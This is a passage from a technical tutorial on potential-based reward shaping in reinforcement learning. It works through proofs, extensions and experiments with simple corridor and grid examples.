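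The difference is easy to miss because negative potentials are common. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the negative distance to the goal, scaled so that the potential was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. An agent standing still at the start therefore got a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 on every step. Over a full episode of 324 steps, that adds up to 3.24, while an agent that reached the goal in 20 steps would get only about 1.1. After discounting, the idle agent's total is about 0.96 and the successful agent's is exactly 1, before counting any reward for reaching the goal. A designer who plotted only the undiscounted sums might wrongly conclude that the shaping rewarded idleness.

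Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested what happens without the penalty for moving away from the goal. Their agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. Some agents got potential-based shaping based on the straight-line distance to the goal. Others got a bonus based on the same distance, but only for moving closer. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that one of these agents could earn about 2.0 in discounted bonuses by stepping back and forth between two neighboring cells, which is roughly what it could get by reaching the goal.

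Agents given the one-sided bonus didn't learn either task in any of their 20 runs, and nearly every test episode ended up in a loop. Agents given potential-based shaping averaged a success rate of 97% on the grid with the wall and 61% on the grid with the lava at the end of training. The experiment covered only two small tasks and one learning algorithm, but the comparison is unusually clean because both groups got the same information about distance. The results don't show that shaping always helps, since agents with no shaping succeeded 100% and 76% of the time.

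### The experiments of 1999

Ng and colleagues tested their method on a square grid, which Klassen describes in his slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The learner starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. At each step, it tries to move north, south, east or west. The move works with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise the learner goes in a random direction. Each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the best policy reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average.

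To find a good potential, they estimated the optimal value. A learner heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress with each attempt, so it should need about (distance / 0.8) attempts, at a cost of 1 each:

Φ₀(*s*) = −(distance from *s* to the goal) / 0.8

Distance here means the number of horizontal and vertical steps. On a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the start is 18 steps from the goal and would have a potential of −22.5.

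Each step towards the goal raises this potential by 1.25, so its total reward is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25. A step away has a total reward of −2.25. If an attempt to move towards the goal makes 0.8 steps of progress on average, its average reward is −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0. This is close to the ideal case in the corridor, where the right moves had zero reward and the wrong one had an immediate negative reward.

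Ng and colleagues also tried half of this potential, 0.5Φ₀, which seriously underestimates how far the learner has to go. A step towards the goal then gives a reward of −0.375 and a step away gives −1.625. The gap is half as large, but the step towards the goal still has the higher reward. They plotted learning curves for both potentials and for a learner with no shaping.

In a second task, the learner had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included the number of flags it had already collected, *n*. The potential depended only on this number and on *t*, a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal:

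Φ₀(*s*) = −*t*(5 − *n* − 0.5) / 5

The task has five stages, counting the last trip to the goal, and the formula treats the learner as halfway through its current stage. If *t* is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, then by 4 at the goal. It doesn't change between flags. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a more finely tuned one, Φ₁, and with no shaping.

A reward of 8 per flag looks much like the subgoal rewards that Sutton and Barto advise against. It is safe here because the state records which flags the learner has taken and the learner can't put one back, so it can't collect the same 8 twice. Every learner that completes the task gets a total of 36 from the shaping, however long it takes. The soccer agent's reward for touching the ball had no such record, so every touch earned the reward again.

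Ng and colleagues report in the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. Their grid was a favorable test because, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, it had no walls, so the distance to the goal was also the length of the shortest route. In a maze, a distance-based potential could reward the learner for walking into a dead end.

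The evidence that learning was faster came entirely from these experiments. Four years later, Laud and DeJong observed that researchers had still done little to analyze which shaping rewards speed up learning and which slow it down. The theorem can't answer this because it is about which policies are best, not how long a learner takes to find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering the learner away from the useful parts of the task.

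## Is a difference of potentials the only safe form?

A flat bonus of 1 at Light is not a difference of potentials, yet it leaves the best route through the corridor unchanged. So other safe rewards exist, at least in a task that the designer understands well. Ng, Harada and Russell's converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* applies when the designer lacks that understanding. They prove that any added reward that is not a difference of potentials may make a suboptimal policy look best "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process).

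Every bonus without the potential-based form misleads the learner in some possible world, but that world may be nothing like the one the learner is in.

### A direct road and a detour

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives a construction similar to the one in the 1999 proof. The construction needs only three states, *A*, *B* and *C*. From *A*, the learner can go straight to *C* or take a detour through *B*. Nothing happens after *C*.

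Let *F*(*A*, *B*) be the bonus for moving from *A* to *B*, and so on. The detour collects a different total bonus from the direct road, and the difference is

Δ = *F*(*A*, *B*) + γ*F*(*B*, *C*) − *F*(*A*, *C*)

If Δ is positive, we can choose task rewards that make the direct road better by Δ/2. The bonus favors the detour by Δ, so adding it makes the detour better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the same choice of task rewards makes the detour better, and adding the bonus then makes the direct road better.

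The trick fails only if Δ is zero for every choice of *A* and *B*. In that case we can rearrange the formula to get

*F*(*A*, *B*) = *F*(*A*, *C*) − γ*F*(*B*, *C*)

If we define the potential of each state as Φ(*s*) = −*F*(*s*, *C*), the right-hand side is γΦ(*B*) − Φ(*A*), which is potential-based shaping. So any bonus without this form has a mismatch somewhere, and in some world that mismatch changes which behavior is optimal.

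A flat bonus of 2 at Light was harmless in the corridor, but only just. Suppose we add a direct road from Start to Food. Moving to Food still gives 10 and γ is still 0.9, so before the bonus, the direct road is worth 10 and the route through Light is worth 9. The bonus is 2 for reaching Light and 0 for reaching Food, so Δ is 2. The direct road is worth 1 more than the route through Light, which is half of Δ.

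| Route from Start | Task reward only | With a flat bonus of 2 at Light | With a potential of 3 at Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to Food | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Through Light to Food | 9 | 11 | 9 |

With the flat bonus, the best policy takes the detour through Light. The learner visits Light once and then eats, so it doesn't loop endlessly. A designer who had learned from the circling bicycle might give the bonus only on the first visit, but the detour would still be worth 11. A one-time bonus for each flag was safe in Ng and colleagues' flag task because every learner had to collect every flag to finish, whereas here the learner can finish without visiting Light.

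Making the bonus smaller doesn't solve the problem either, because any positive flat bonus changes the best route for some road. A bonus of 0.1 is harmless with this road, but if the food at the end of it were worth 9.05 instead of 10, the route through Light would be worth more, at 9.1.

A bonus that depends on the action has an even simpler counterexample. Suppose the designer gives a larger bonus for pushing a door open than for pulling it open. If both actions lead to the same place and there is no task reward, they are equally good without the bonus, but the bonus makes pulling suboptimal.

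Lu and colleagues prove the result for games with several players, where a Nash equilibrium takes the place of an optimal policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, but any other bonus may change them in some game. The counterexample is the same three-state world, with added players whose actions have no effect.

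### Knowing the map isn't enough

The designer of a real corridor could object that it has no direct road. The 1999 proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about which moves are possible, so the counterexample can include any road, even one that amounts to teleportation. Designers usually know more than that; someone training a robot on a grid knows that it can only move to a neighboring square, even without knowing where the walls are.

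In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave represent the designer's knowledge as a graph of the moves that might be possible. Some of these moves may be impossible in the real world, but no others are possible. They prove that potential-based shaping with bounded potentials is still the only added reward that is safe in every world consistent with the graph. The main condition is that wherever the graph allows two different next states, it also allows the learner to have a separate action for each.

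The original corridor meets this condition, because the learner at Light can choose between Start and Food. Jenner and colleagues count a bonus as safe only if it works for every task reward, so a flat bonus of 2 must still be unsafe for some task reward on the same map. If the food were worth 5 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 1.06, below the bonus of 2, and the best policy would be never to eat. To be sure that the bonus is harmless, the designer has to know something about the task reward as well as the map.

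Their proof uses an analogy with physics. Lifting a box onto a shelf takes the same work against gravity by any route, because the work depends only on the difference in height. Physicists call such a force conservative, and it is the gradient, or slope, of a potential. Jenner and colleagues call a bonus conservative if all endless paths from the same state collect the same discounted total. Potential-based shaping has this property because its sum telescopes. They prove the converse, that every conservative bonus comes from a potential. Skalse and Abate similarly show that only potential-based shaping adds the same constant to the total of every path from a given state.

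The analogy also suggests a way to check a bonus without examining endless paths. Jenner and colleagues call two routes a diamond if each takes two steps and both start and end in the same places, such as north then east and east then north. If both routes collect the same discounted bonus on every diamond, the bonus is conservative, provided that any two moves from the same state can be continued to a common state, as they can on an open grid. A flat bonus for entering one square fails this check on any diamond where one route goes through that square and the other goes around it.

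The check doesn't work in the corridor. Moving from Light to Food ends the run, so that path can't rejoin one that went back to Start. The flat bonus would therefore pass, because there is no such pair of paths to compare.

The bound on the potentials matters too. A learner at a fork must walk either left or right forever, and gets a bonus of 1 for each step to the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, this bonus can be written as a difference of potentials, with a potential of 0 at the fork and everywhere to the left, 1.11 one step to the right, 2.35 after two steps, and so on. The discounted bonuses add up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 for walking right forever, compared with 0 for walking left. The potential grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the last term of the telescoping sum never approaches zero. This can't happen with a finite number of states, which the 1999 theorem assumes.

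### What a designer could do in a fully known world

Suppose instead that the designer knows everything about one particular world, including the task reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change to the reward that keeps the same optimal policies in that world. The new reward is safe if we can assign a number Ψ(*s*) to each state so that, for every action,

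E[new reward + γΨ(*s′*)] ≤ Ψ(*s*)

The two sides must be equal for exactly the actions that were optimal before. Ψ is then the value of each state under the new reward. Those actions achieve this value, and all others must fall short of it, though it doesn't matter by how much.

In the original corridor with a flat bonus of 2, we can set Ψ to 11 at Start, 10 at Light and 0 at Food. With a bonus of 3, Ψ at Start has to be 12.

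| Move | Left-hand side, bonus of 2 | Left-hand side, bonus of 3 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Light | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 | 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 | Equal to Ψ(Start) |
| Light to Food | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Equal to Ψ(Light) |
| Light back to Start | 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | Less than 10 |

The bonus of 2 passes and the bonus of 3 fails on the last line. This class is much wider than potential-based shaping, but to use it, the designer already has to know which actions are optimal.

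Far fewer changes are safe if the designer wants to preserve the whole ranking of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in a given world the same way only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other. These changes are potential-based shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

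This gives a new way to see why a small flat bonus was harmless in the corridor. Policies there differ only in how often they turn back at Light, and a bonus below the threshold of about 2.11 doesn't change their order. Every move has a certain outcome, so there is nothing to move between outcomes. The bonus must therefore be equivalent to a potential plus a change in the size of the food reward. Solving for the two, we find that a flat bonus of *b* has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the food reward by

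1 − (0.09 / 0.19)*b* ≈ 1 − 0.474*b*

| Flat bonus at Light | Equivalent food reward with no bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.11 | 0 |
| 3 | −4.2 |

So a flat bonus of 2 has the same effect as replacing a meal worth 10 with one worth about 0.5. The learner should still eat, but the advantage of going on over turning back at Light shrinks from 1.9 to 0.1, a difference the learner could easily miss if its estimates are noisy. A bonus of 3 has the same effect as giving the food a negative reward.

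With the direct road in place, no such equivalence exists. A bonus of 0.5 still leaves the direct road best, at 10 against 9.5, but it changes the order of some worse policies. One policy takes the direct road 65% of the time and otherwise visits Light and returns to Start to choose again. Without the bonus, this policy is worth about 9.07, slightly more than the 9 from always eating by way of Light. With the bonus, it is worth 9.32, less than the 9.5 from always going through Light. This might matter for a learner that never finds the best policy.

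Moving reward between outcomes is harmless only as long as their probabilities stay the same. Suppose a slippery step takes the learner to Light half the time and leaves it at Start otherwise. A bonus of 2 for Light and −2 for Start averages out to zero. If the designer moves the learner to a less slippery floor, where the step works 90% of the time, the same bonus averages 1.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that moving reward in this way can give any average reward to actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. They also point out that if these probabilities change for every action, a reward that was equivalent to the true one in the old world could make any policy look optimal in the new one. This is a serious concern for robots trained in simulation, because a simulator never quite matches reality. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because its guarantee holds for any probabilities.

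### Advice about actions

Potentials can be an awkward way to express what a designer knows. A driving instructor might want to say "brake here", which is about an action, not about how good it is to be at a certain place. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials that depend on both the state and the action. The shaping reward becomes

*F* = γΦ(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s*, *a*)

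where *a′* is the action the learner takes next. The sum still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(*s*₀, *a*₀), which depends on the learner's first action. The learner therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses.

Suppose the advice in the original corridor is to move from Light to Food, with a potential of 5 for that action and 0 for everything else.

| Action at Light | True value | Value with shaping | Potential added back |
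|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to Food | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Turn back | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

A learner that compared the shaped values directly would turn back, which is the opposite of the advice. Adding the potential back corrects the values. The advice still helps at the beginning, because if all the learned values start at 0, adding the potential gives 5 for going on and 0 for turning back, so the learner tries the food first.

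Jenner and colleagues get the same extension from their analogy with physics, which also shows why the correction is necessary. With potentials that depend on actions, two paths have the same total only if they share their first and last moves as well as their first and last states, but a learner choosing between two actions is comparing paths with different first moves.

*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) shows that a learner using soft Q-learning can also still find an optimal policy under potential-based shaping. Soft Q-learning is based on soft action values, which keep the learner's choices partly random.

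### Turning any bonus into a potential

Both kinds of potential still require the designer to come up with one. It would be more convenient to write down any bonus, such as 3 for reaching Light, and let a program find a potential that produces it. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2015. The learner keeps a second set of estimates, Φ(*s*, *a*), which it trains in the usual way but with the bonus turned negative. Once these estimates settle, they satisfy

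Φ(*s*, *a*) = −bonus + γΦ(*s′*, *a′*)

on average. Rearranged, this says that γΦ(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s*, *a*) equals the bonus, so the shaping reward is exactly what the designer asked for. It seems to follow that any bonus can be made safe.

That can't be right, because a flat bonus of 3 in the corridor makes it best never to eat. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later identified the flaw. Because the potential depends on actions, the learner has to add its current value back when choosing an action. The 2015 scheme treated this correction as unnecessary because the potential started at zero, but the potential changes during training.

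For a learner that goes back and forth forever in the corridor, the second set of estimates settles at about −14.2 for turning back at Light and 0 for eating.

| Action at Light | Value with shaping | Potential added back |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 10 | 10 |
| Go back and forth forever | 14.2 | 0 |

Without the correction, the scheme gives the flat bonus, with all its problems. With it, the learner eats, but the bonus cancels out exactly and no longer guides the learner once the potential has settled. The scheme therefore can't both be safe and keep giving the designer's bonus in full.

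Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) as an alternative. The learner estimates the values of its actions from the task reward alone. It keeps a separate estimate of the advice, which affects only its choices and has a weight that falls to zero over time. Suppose that in the corridor the advice for turning back at Light stays at 14.2. Turning back has a true value of 8.1, so the learner switches to eating when 8.1 + 14.2 × weight drops below 10, at a weight of about 0.13. It follows the bad advice until then, but the advice doesn't change its final behavior.

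The necessity result doesn't apply to PIES because PIES leaves the reward unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* separates additive shaping from guidance that works alongside the reward, and PIES is the second kind. But PIES offers no protection during training, so if the designer reduces the weight too slowly, the learner may spend most of its training time near the light.

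### Rewarding curiosity

Bonuses for curiosity are harder to convert to a safe form. They reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar states or for seeing something it failed to predict, which helps when the task reward is very rare. But a learner rewarded for surprise may stop in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next picture. The bonus also depends on everything the learner has seen so far, so it isn't a fixed function of the state.

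Forbes and colleagues developed a series of conversions for such bonuses. Potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM, gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts their total at the end of the episode, adjusted for discounting. Suppose the corridor learner gets 3 at Light on its first move, turns back, gets 3 again on its third move, and then eats. The discounted total is 3 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.43. The last move comes three steps after the first, so PBIM subtracts 5.43 / 0.729, or about 7.4, on that move. Every completed run then has a total discounted bonus of zero.

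The method depends on a time limit, because a learner that never finished would keep all of its shaping reward. The fork example with the growing potential had the same problem. Here, the pending deduction grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so it drops out of the sum only if it is eventually made.

In small grid tasks, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, Forbes and colleagues found that PBIM kept the learner from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training. They then extended PBIM to generalized reward matching (GRM), which can cancel each bonus at a chosen later step instead of at the end of the episode.

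Long episodes are a problem for both methods, perhaps partly because the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows with the delay between them. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a penalty of about 1.1 after ten steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. A single penalty of that size would outweigh almost any task reward. Applying the penalty sooner keeps it small, but also removes the encouragement sooner.

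Forbes and colleagues similarly judged GRM and PIES unsuitable for tasks with long episodes and a lot of exploration. Their later method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), no longer requires every path to collect the same total bonus. Actions can earn different amounts, as long as the difference doesn't change which ones are optimal. They found that agents playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where points are extremely rare, made better use of curiosity bonuses with ADOPS than with the earlier conversions.

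This is the same freedom that Skalse and colleagues' inequality describes, and it has the same drawback. To know how much bonus a wrong action can safely have, one needs to know how much worse it is than the best one. A learner in the middle of training can only estimate this, so the protection can be no better than the estimates. They are likely to be poor early in training, when curiosity matters most.

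### Potentials over what the learner knows

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) instead treat the learner's knowledge as part of its state. Two learners at Light are then in different states if only one has found the food. A potential can depend on this knowledge, so the designer can reward learning something in the same way as reaching a place.

For instance, let the potential in the original corridor be the number of different places the learner has seen, set to 0 at the end of the run. The learner starts with a potential of 1. Its first visit to Light raises the potential to 2 and gives a novelty bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Going back to Start gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, as does every later visit to Light. The shaping rewards telescope as usual, so the route to the food is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 8, which is the original 9 minus the starting potential of 1.

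This also explains what is wrong with a reward for surprise. Static on a television screen is always surprising, but watching it teaches the learner nothing useful. A potential that measured useful knowledge would not change while the learner watched, so the learner would get no bonus.

The guarantee applies most directly to meta-learning, in which a program practices on many related tasks to learn how to explore new ones. A policy here is a way of learning, because it specifies an action for each state of knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues proved that shaping with these potentials can't make a worse way of learning look better, and tested the method on slot machines with unknown odds.

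An ordinary learner trains on one task, and its policy usually ignores how much it knows, so the guarantee needs an extra condition. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the method still resists exploitation if the potential has an upper limit and never falls as the learner gains experience. Such a potential must eventually level off. In a task that never ends, every action then earns almost the same small bonus, (γ − 1)Φ, so the bonus no longer favors one action over another. They demonstrated this in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

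## What does a safe cue reward still change?

A potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes the reward on nearly every step, so it can change what the learner does before it finds that policy. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving a learner potential-based shaping rewards has the same effect as giving it no extra reward and adding Φ to its initial value estimates.

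### Two learners in the corridor

Suppose two learners walk the corridor from Start to Light to Food and correct each estimate by the full prediction error. The first gets shaping rewards from a potential of 3 at Light and starts with all its estimates at 0. The second gets only the task reward but starts with an estimate of 3 for both actions at Light.

| Move | Prediction error with shaping rewards | Prediction error with a head start of Φ |
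|---|---|---|
| Start to Light | 2.7 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2.7 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 |
| Light to Food | 7 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 7 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = 7 |

After this run, the first learner estimates 7 for eating and 0 for turning back, and the second estimates 10 and 3. Their estimates at Light still differ by 3, but both rate eating 7 higher than turning back. On the second run, the move from Start to Light gives an error of 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 − 2.7 = 6.3 for the first learner and 0.9 × 10 − 2.7 = 6.3 for the second. Both now have the correct estimate of 9 for Start.

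Both learners' errors contain γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). It appears in the first learner's error as the shaping reward, and in the second's because its estimates for the next and current states include their potentials. If the two learners have made the same corrections so far, the rest of their errors is also equal, so their next corrections are the same. Both start with no corrections, so their corrections stay equal at every step.

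This assumes that both learners have the same experiences, which depends on how they choose actions. Wiewiora proved that they choose each action with the same probability if their rule for choosing depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. The usual rules meet this condition: always taking the action with the highest estimate, taking it except for an occasional random action (ε-greedy), and softmax, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. The result doesn't cover a learner that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their estimates. With estimates of 7 and 0, such a learner would always eat, but with 10 and 3 it would eat only 77% of the time.

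Wiewiora gives the proof for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of action values, and notes that the proof extends to Sarsa and to learners that keep a fading record of recent choices. For a learner with a table, he recommends writing the potential into the table at the start instead of using shaping rewards. This is harder with a neural network because the designer can't simply fill in a starting value for each state, so shaping may still be useful there.

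### A belief that experience can correct

The equivalence suggests thinking of the potential behind a safe cue reward as changing the learner's initial estimate of how much reward will follow, without adding anything to the learner's objective. A flat bonus does add to the objective, and more experience won't remove that addition.

In the corridor, a trained learner still gets a shaping reward of 2.7 every time it reaches Light. But the prediction error there is 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 − 9 = 0, so the reward causes no further learning.

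The effect of a false belief wears off in the same way. Suppose the designer wrongly thinks that Start is very valuable and gives it a potential of 20, with 0 for Light and Food. Each run begins at Light. The learner has eaten once, so its estimate for eating is 10. When it first tries turning back, its estimate for that action jumps to 0.9 × 20 = 18, well above the estimate for eating. But when the learner walks from Start to Light again, it finds nothing on the way, and its estimate for Start falls to 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. Over the next three trips back, the estimate for turning back falls to 14.6, then 11.8, then 9.6. That is less than 10, so the learner eats, after four trips back to Start in total. If the designer had instead given a flat bonus of 18 for each arrival at Start, going back forever would have been the learner's best choice.

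However, experience can correct a learner's estimate of an action's value only if the learner tries that action. A learner that starts with a low estimate for the best action may not try it for a long time. If the designer stops training early, the final policy may still reflect errors in the potential.

### What a good potential buys

A learner that starts with roughly the right values has less to learn. The effect on learning time is hard to determine, because it depends on how the learner explores.

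Laud and DeJong approached the problem through the reward horizon, which was only one move in the corridor when the potential equaled the optimal values. They designed a simple algorithm that is given the horizon and finds the best action for one state at a time by trying every plan that fits within the horizon. If there are four actions and each move has only one possible outcome, a horizon of 2 means 16 plans, while a horizon of 10 means more than a million. Learning time therefore grows exponentially with the horizon, so even a small reduction in the horizon saves a lot of time.

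But the algorithm's learning time doesn't depend on the total number of states. The learner only has to know what to do in the states a good policy is likely to visit, which Laud and DeJong call the critical region. On an open grid of 100 by 100 squares, for example, a shortest route between opposite corners goes through 199 of the 10,000 squares, and a learner with good feedback can ignore most of the others.

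They also tested a standard Q-learning program on a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions in each run. They took a shaping reward that had worked well before and varied its delay. When the reward came after every action, the walker averaged 11 meters after 1,400 runs. Reaching that distance took 2,700 runs when the learner instead received the average reward for every five actions at the end of each block, 4,500 runs with blocks of 15, and 7,000 with no shaping. The information was similar in all three shaped versions, so much of the difference between them came from the delay. However, the theory and the experiment concern informative extra rewards in general, not only potentials.

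A rough guess at the values can also help a learner decide which states not to explore. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analyze a learner that gets a bonus for trying actions it has rarely tried. Without further knowledge, such a learner may have to visit every state at least once. Gupta and colleagues assume the designer can supply a guess at each state's optimal value, and that the true value is at most β times the guess.

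Suppose going left at a fork is worth 9, and the designer's guess for the room on the right is 4. If β is 1.5, the room is worth at most 6. After a few visits, the learner can rule out the room and everything reachable only through it. Gupta and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the learner loses during training, compared with following the best policy from the start. The main term in that limit depends on the number of states the learner can't rule out using the guess, which may be far smaller than the total.

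Their simulations fit this account. The guess helped a lot in a maze where the learner started in the middle and the goal was on the left, because the learner could skip much of the right-hand side. It helped less in a single corridor, where there was little to skip. Guesses that were off by a moderate factor worked about as well as more accurate ones, but very poor guesses slowed learning.

Gupta and colleagues' learner uses the guess to scale its exploration bonuses and cap its value estimates. Their method doesn't add a difference of potentials to the reward, so this isn't quite a result about potential-based shaping. The cap constrains the learner more than a potential would. If the best route were worth more than β times the guess, the learner could wrongly rule it out, and the cap would keep the estimate from rising to correct the mistake.

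### Why adding a constant matters

Adding the same number to the potential of every state except those where the run ends gives the learner no new information about which states are better. But it raises or lowers all the starting estimates, which can determine whether the learner learns quickly or not at all.

Wiewiora warned about this in tasks where the learner has to reach a goal. If the estimates start too low, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they start too high and each action has only one possible outcome, the time grows much more slowly, because the learner tries something else whenever an action turns out worse than estimated.

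Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that learning can be very sensitive to the initial value estimates. They trained a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid, using the exact optimal values as the potential. As in the corridor, the reward for a single step should then be enough to tell a good move from a bad one. When the estimates started at 0, the Q-learner learned quickly, though it took longer to become consistent. When they started at 1 or −1, it hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps.

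Starting the estimates at 1 is too optimistic, so the learner has to try every action, perhaps several times, before its estimates fall far enough for it to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Starting at −1 is too pessimistic. If γ is 0.95 and the learner's first move in some state is a wrong one with a reward of −0.02, correcting by the full error gives a new estimate of −0.02 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.97. This is higher than the −1 of the actions it hasn't tried, so it repeats the wrong move.

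If all estimates start at *Q*₀, trying an action once raises its estimate when its reward is more than (1 − γ)*Q*₀. Müller and Kudenko therefore add a constant to the potential so that rewards for good steps are above this threshold and rewards for bad steps are below it. Suppose that each step in a task has a reward of −1, and that shaping adds 0.2 to a good step and −0.2 to a bad one. The totals are −0.8 and −1.2. If the estimates start at 0, both steps look worse than any untried action after one try, so the learner turns away from both. With γ at 0.95, subtracting 20 from every potential adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to each step. The totals become 0.2 and −0.2, so one try raises the estimate for the good step and lowers the estimate for the bad one.

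One experiment tested the effect of adding different constants to a potential based on the true distance to the goal in a grid. When the only reward came at the goal, the learner found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched its starting estimates. It failed with the other constants, even though the potential still ranked every square correctly by its distance to the goal.

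The method causes a problem at the end of the run, where the potential has to stay at zero. Subtracting 20 everywhere else adds 20 to the reward for the last step, wherever that step leads. In the version of the task with −1 per step, Müller and Kudenko also ended runs after 250 steps and treated the last square as an ending with zero potential. Some learners then kept returning to a square where time had once run out. With the matching constant, a learner either solved the task very quickly or didn't solve it at all within the training time.

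The adjustment partly carried over to neural networks. In Mountain Car, where each step has a reward of −1, the constant that cancels this reward gave the best results. In Cart Pole, where the reward is 1 for each step the cart keeps a pole upright, every shift that left the step reward unchanged or lowered it beat learning without shaping. With shifts that raised it, agents had almost no success, even though the potential's ranking of pole angles was the same in every case.

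Even with a constant added, a step in the right direction can earn a negative shaping reward. If γ is 0.9 and the step raises the potential from 3 to 3.2, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 3.2 − 3 = −0.12. With positive potentials this happens whenever the improvement is small enough, and with negative potentials a small step backwards can earn a positive reward.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, found that discounting the potential could make learning unstable. They were teaching a simulated humanoid robot to run, and they solved the problem by leaving γ out of the shaping reward, though not out of the rest of the algorithm. This gives up the guarantee, but we can say by how much:

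Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) = [γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)] + (1 − γ)Φ(*s′*)

The first part is ordinary potential-based shaping, and the second is a flat bonus. In the corridor, with a potential of 3 at Light, the flat bonus is 0.3, well below the harmful level of about 2.11. The learner would give up eating only if the potential were more than 21.1. For the robot, γ was 0.99, so the flat bonus was 1% of the potential.

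Jeon and colleagues used this almost-safe shaping to encourage an upright body, a certain height and symmetrical legs, and compared it with rewarding the same things directly. Both approaches also included basic rewards for running at the right speed and not falling over. All the versions learned at a similar pace, with the potentials only marginally faster. But results with the potentials varied less from run to run, and the potentials still worked with weights ten times larger or smaller. When the direct rewards had larger weights, the robot pursued them at the expense of running well.

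Jeon and colleagues picked 0.60 meters by hand as a suitable height for the robot's body. When they rewarded that height directly, the robot ran at an average of 0.596 meters. When they used a potential instead, it settled at 0.639 meters and scored slightly higher on the basic rewards. In the potential, 0.60 meters served as a belief about which height would work rather than as a goal, so the robot could still learn a better one.

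### 160 runs on two small grids

Khabibullaev and Dandekar carefully tested how safe potentials affect learning, using the same grids with a wall or a line of lava in which no agent with a one-sided bonus learned. The two tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing learning programs. The gap in the wall or the lava moves from one episode to the next. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no task reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes.

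The agents had no memory and saw either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. They learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This algorithm adjusts a policy in small steps, using a second network, the critic, to estimate values. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran 16 combinations of task, view and reward ten times each, for 3 million steps per run, and chose their main comparisons in advance.

The experiment compared two safe potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around the obstacles. The table gives the success rate in tests, averaged over the whole of training. Learning earlier and reaching a higher success rate both raise this average.

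| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | Not tested |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | Not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task. Its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger view (*p* = 0.0499) and more clearly significant with the smaller one (*p* = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference on this task. Both potentials are guaranteed to leave optimal behavior unchanged, so that guarantee can't explain why only one of them helped.

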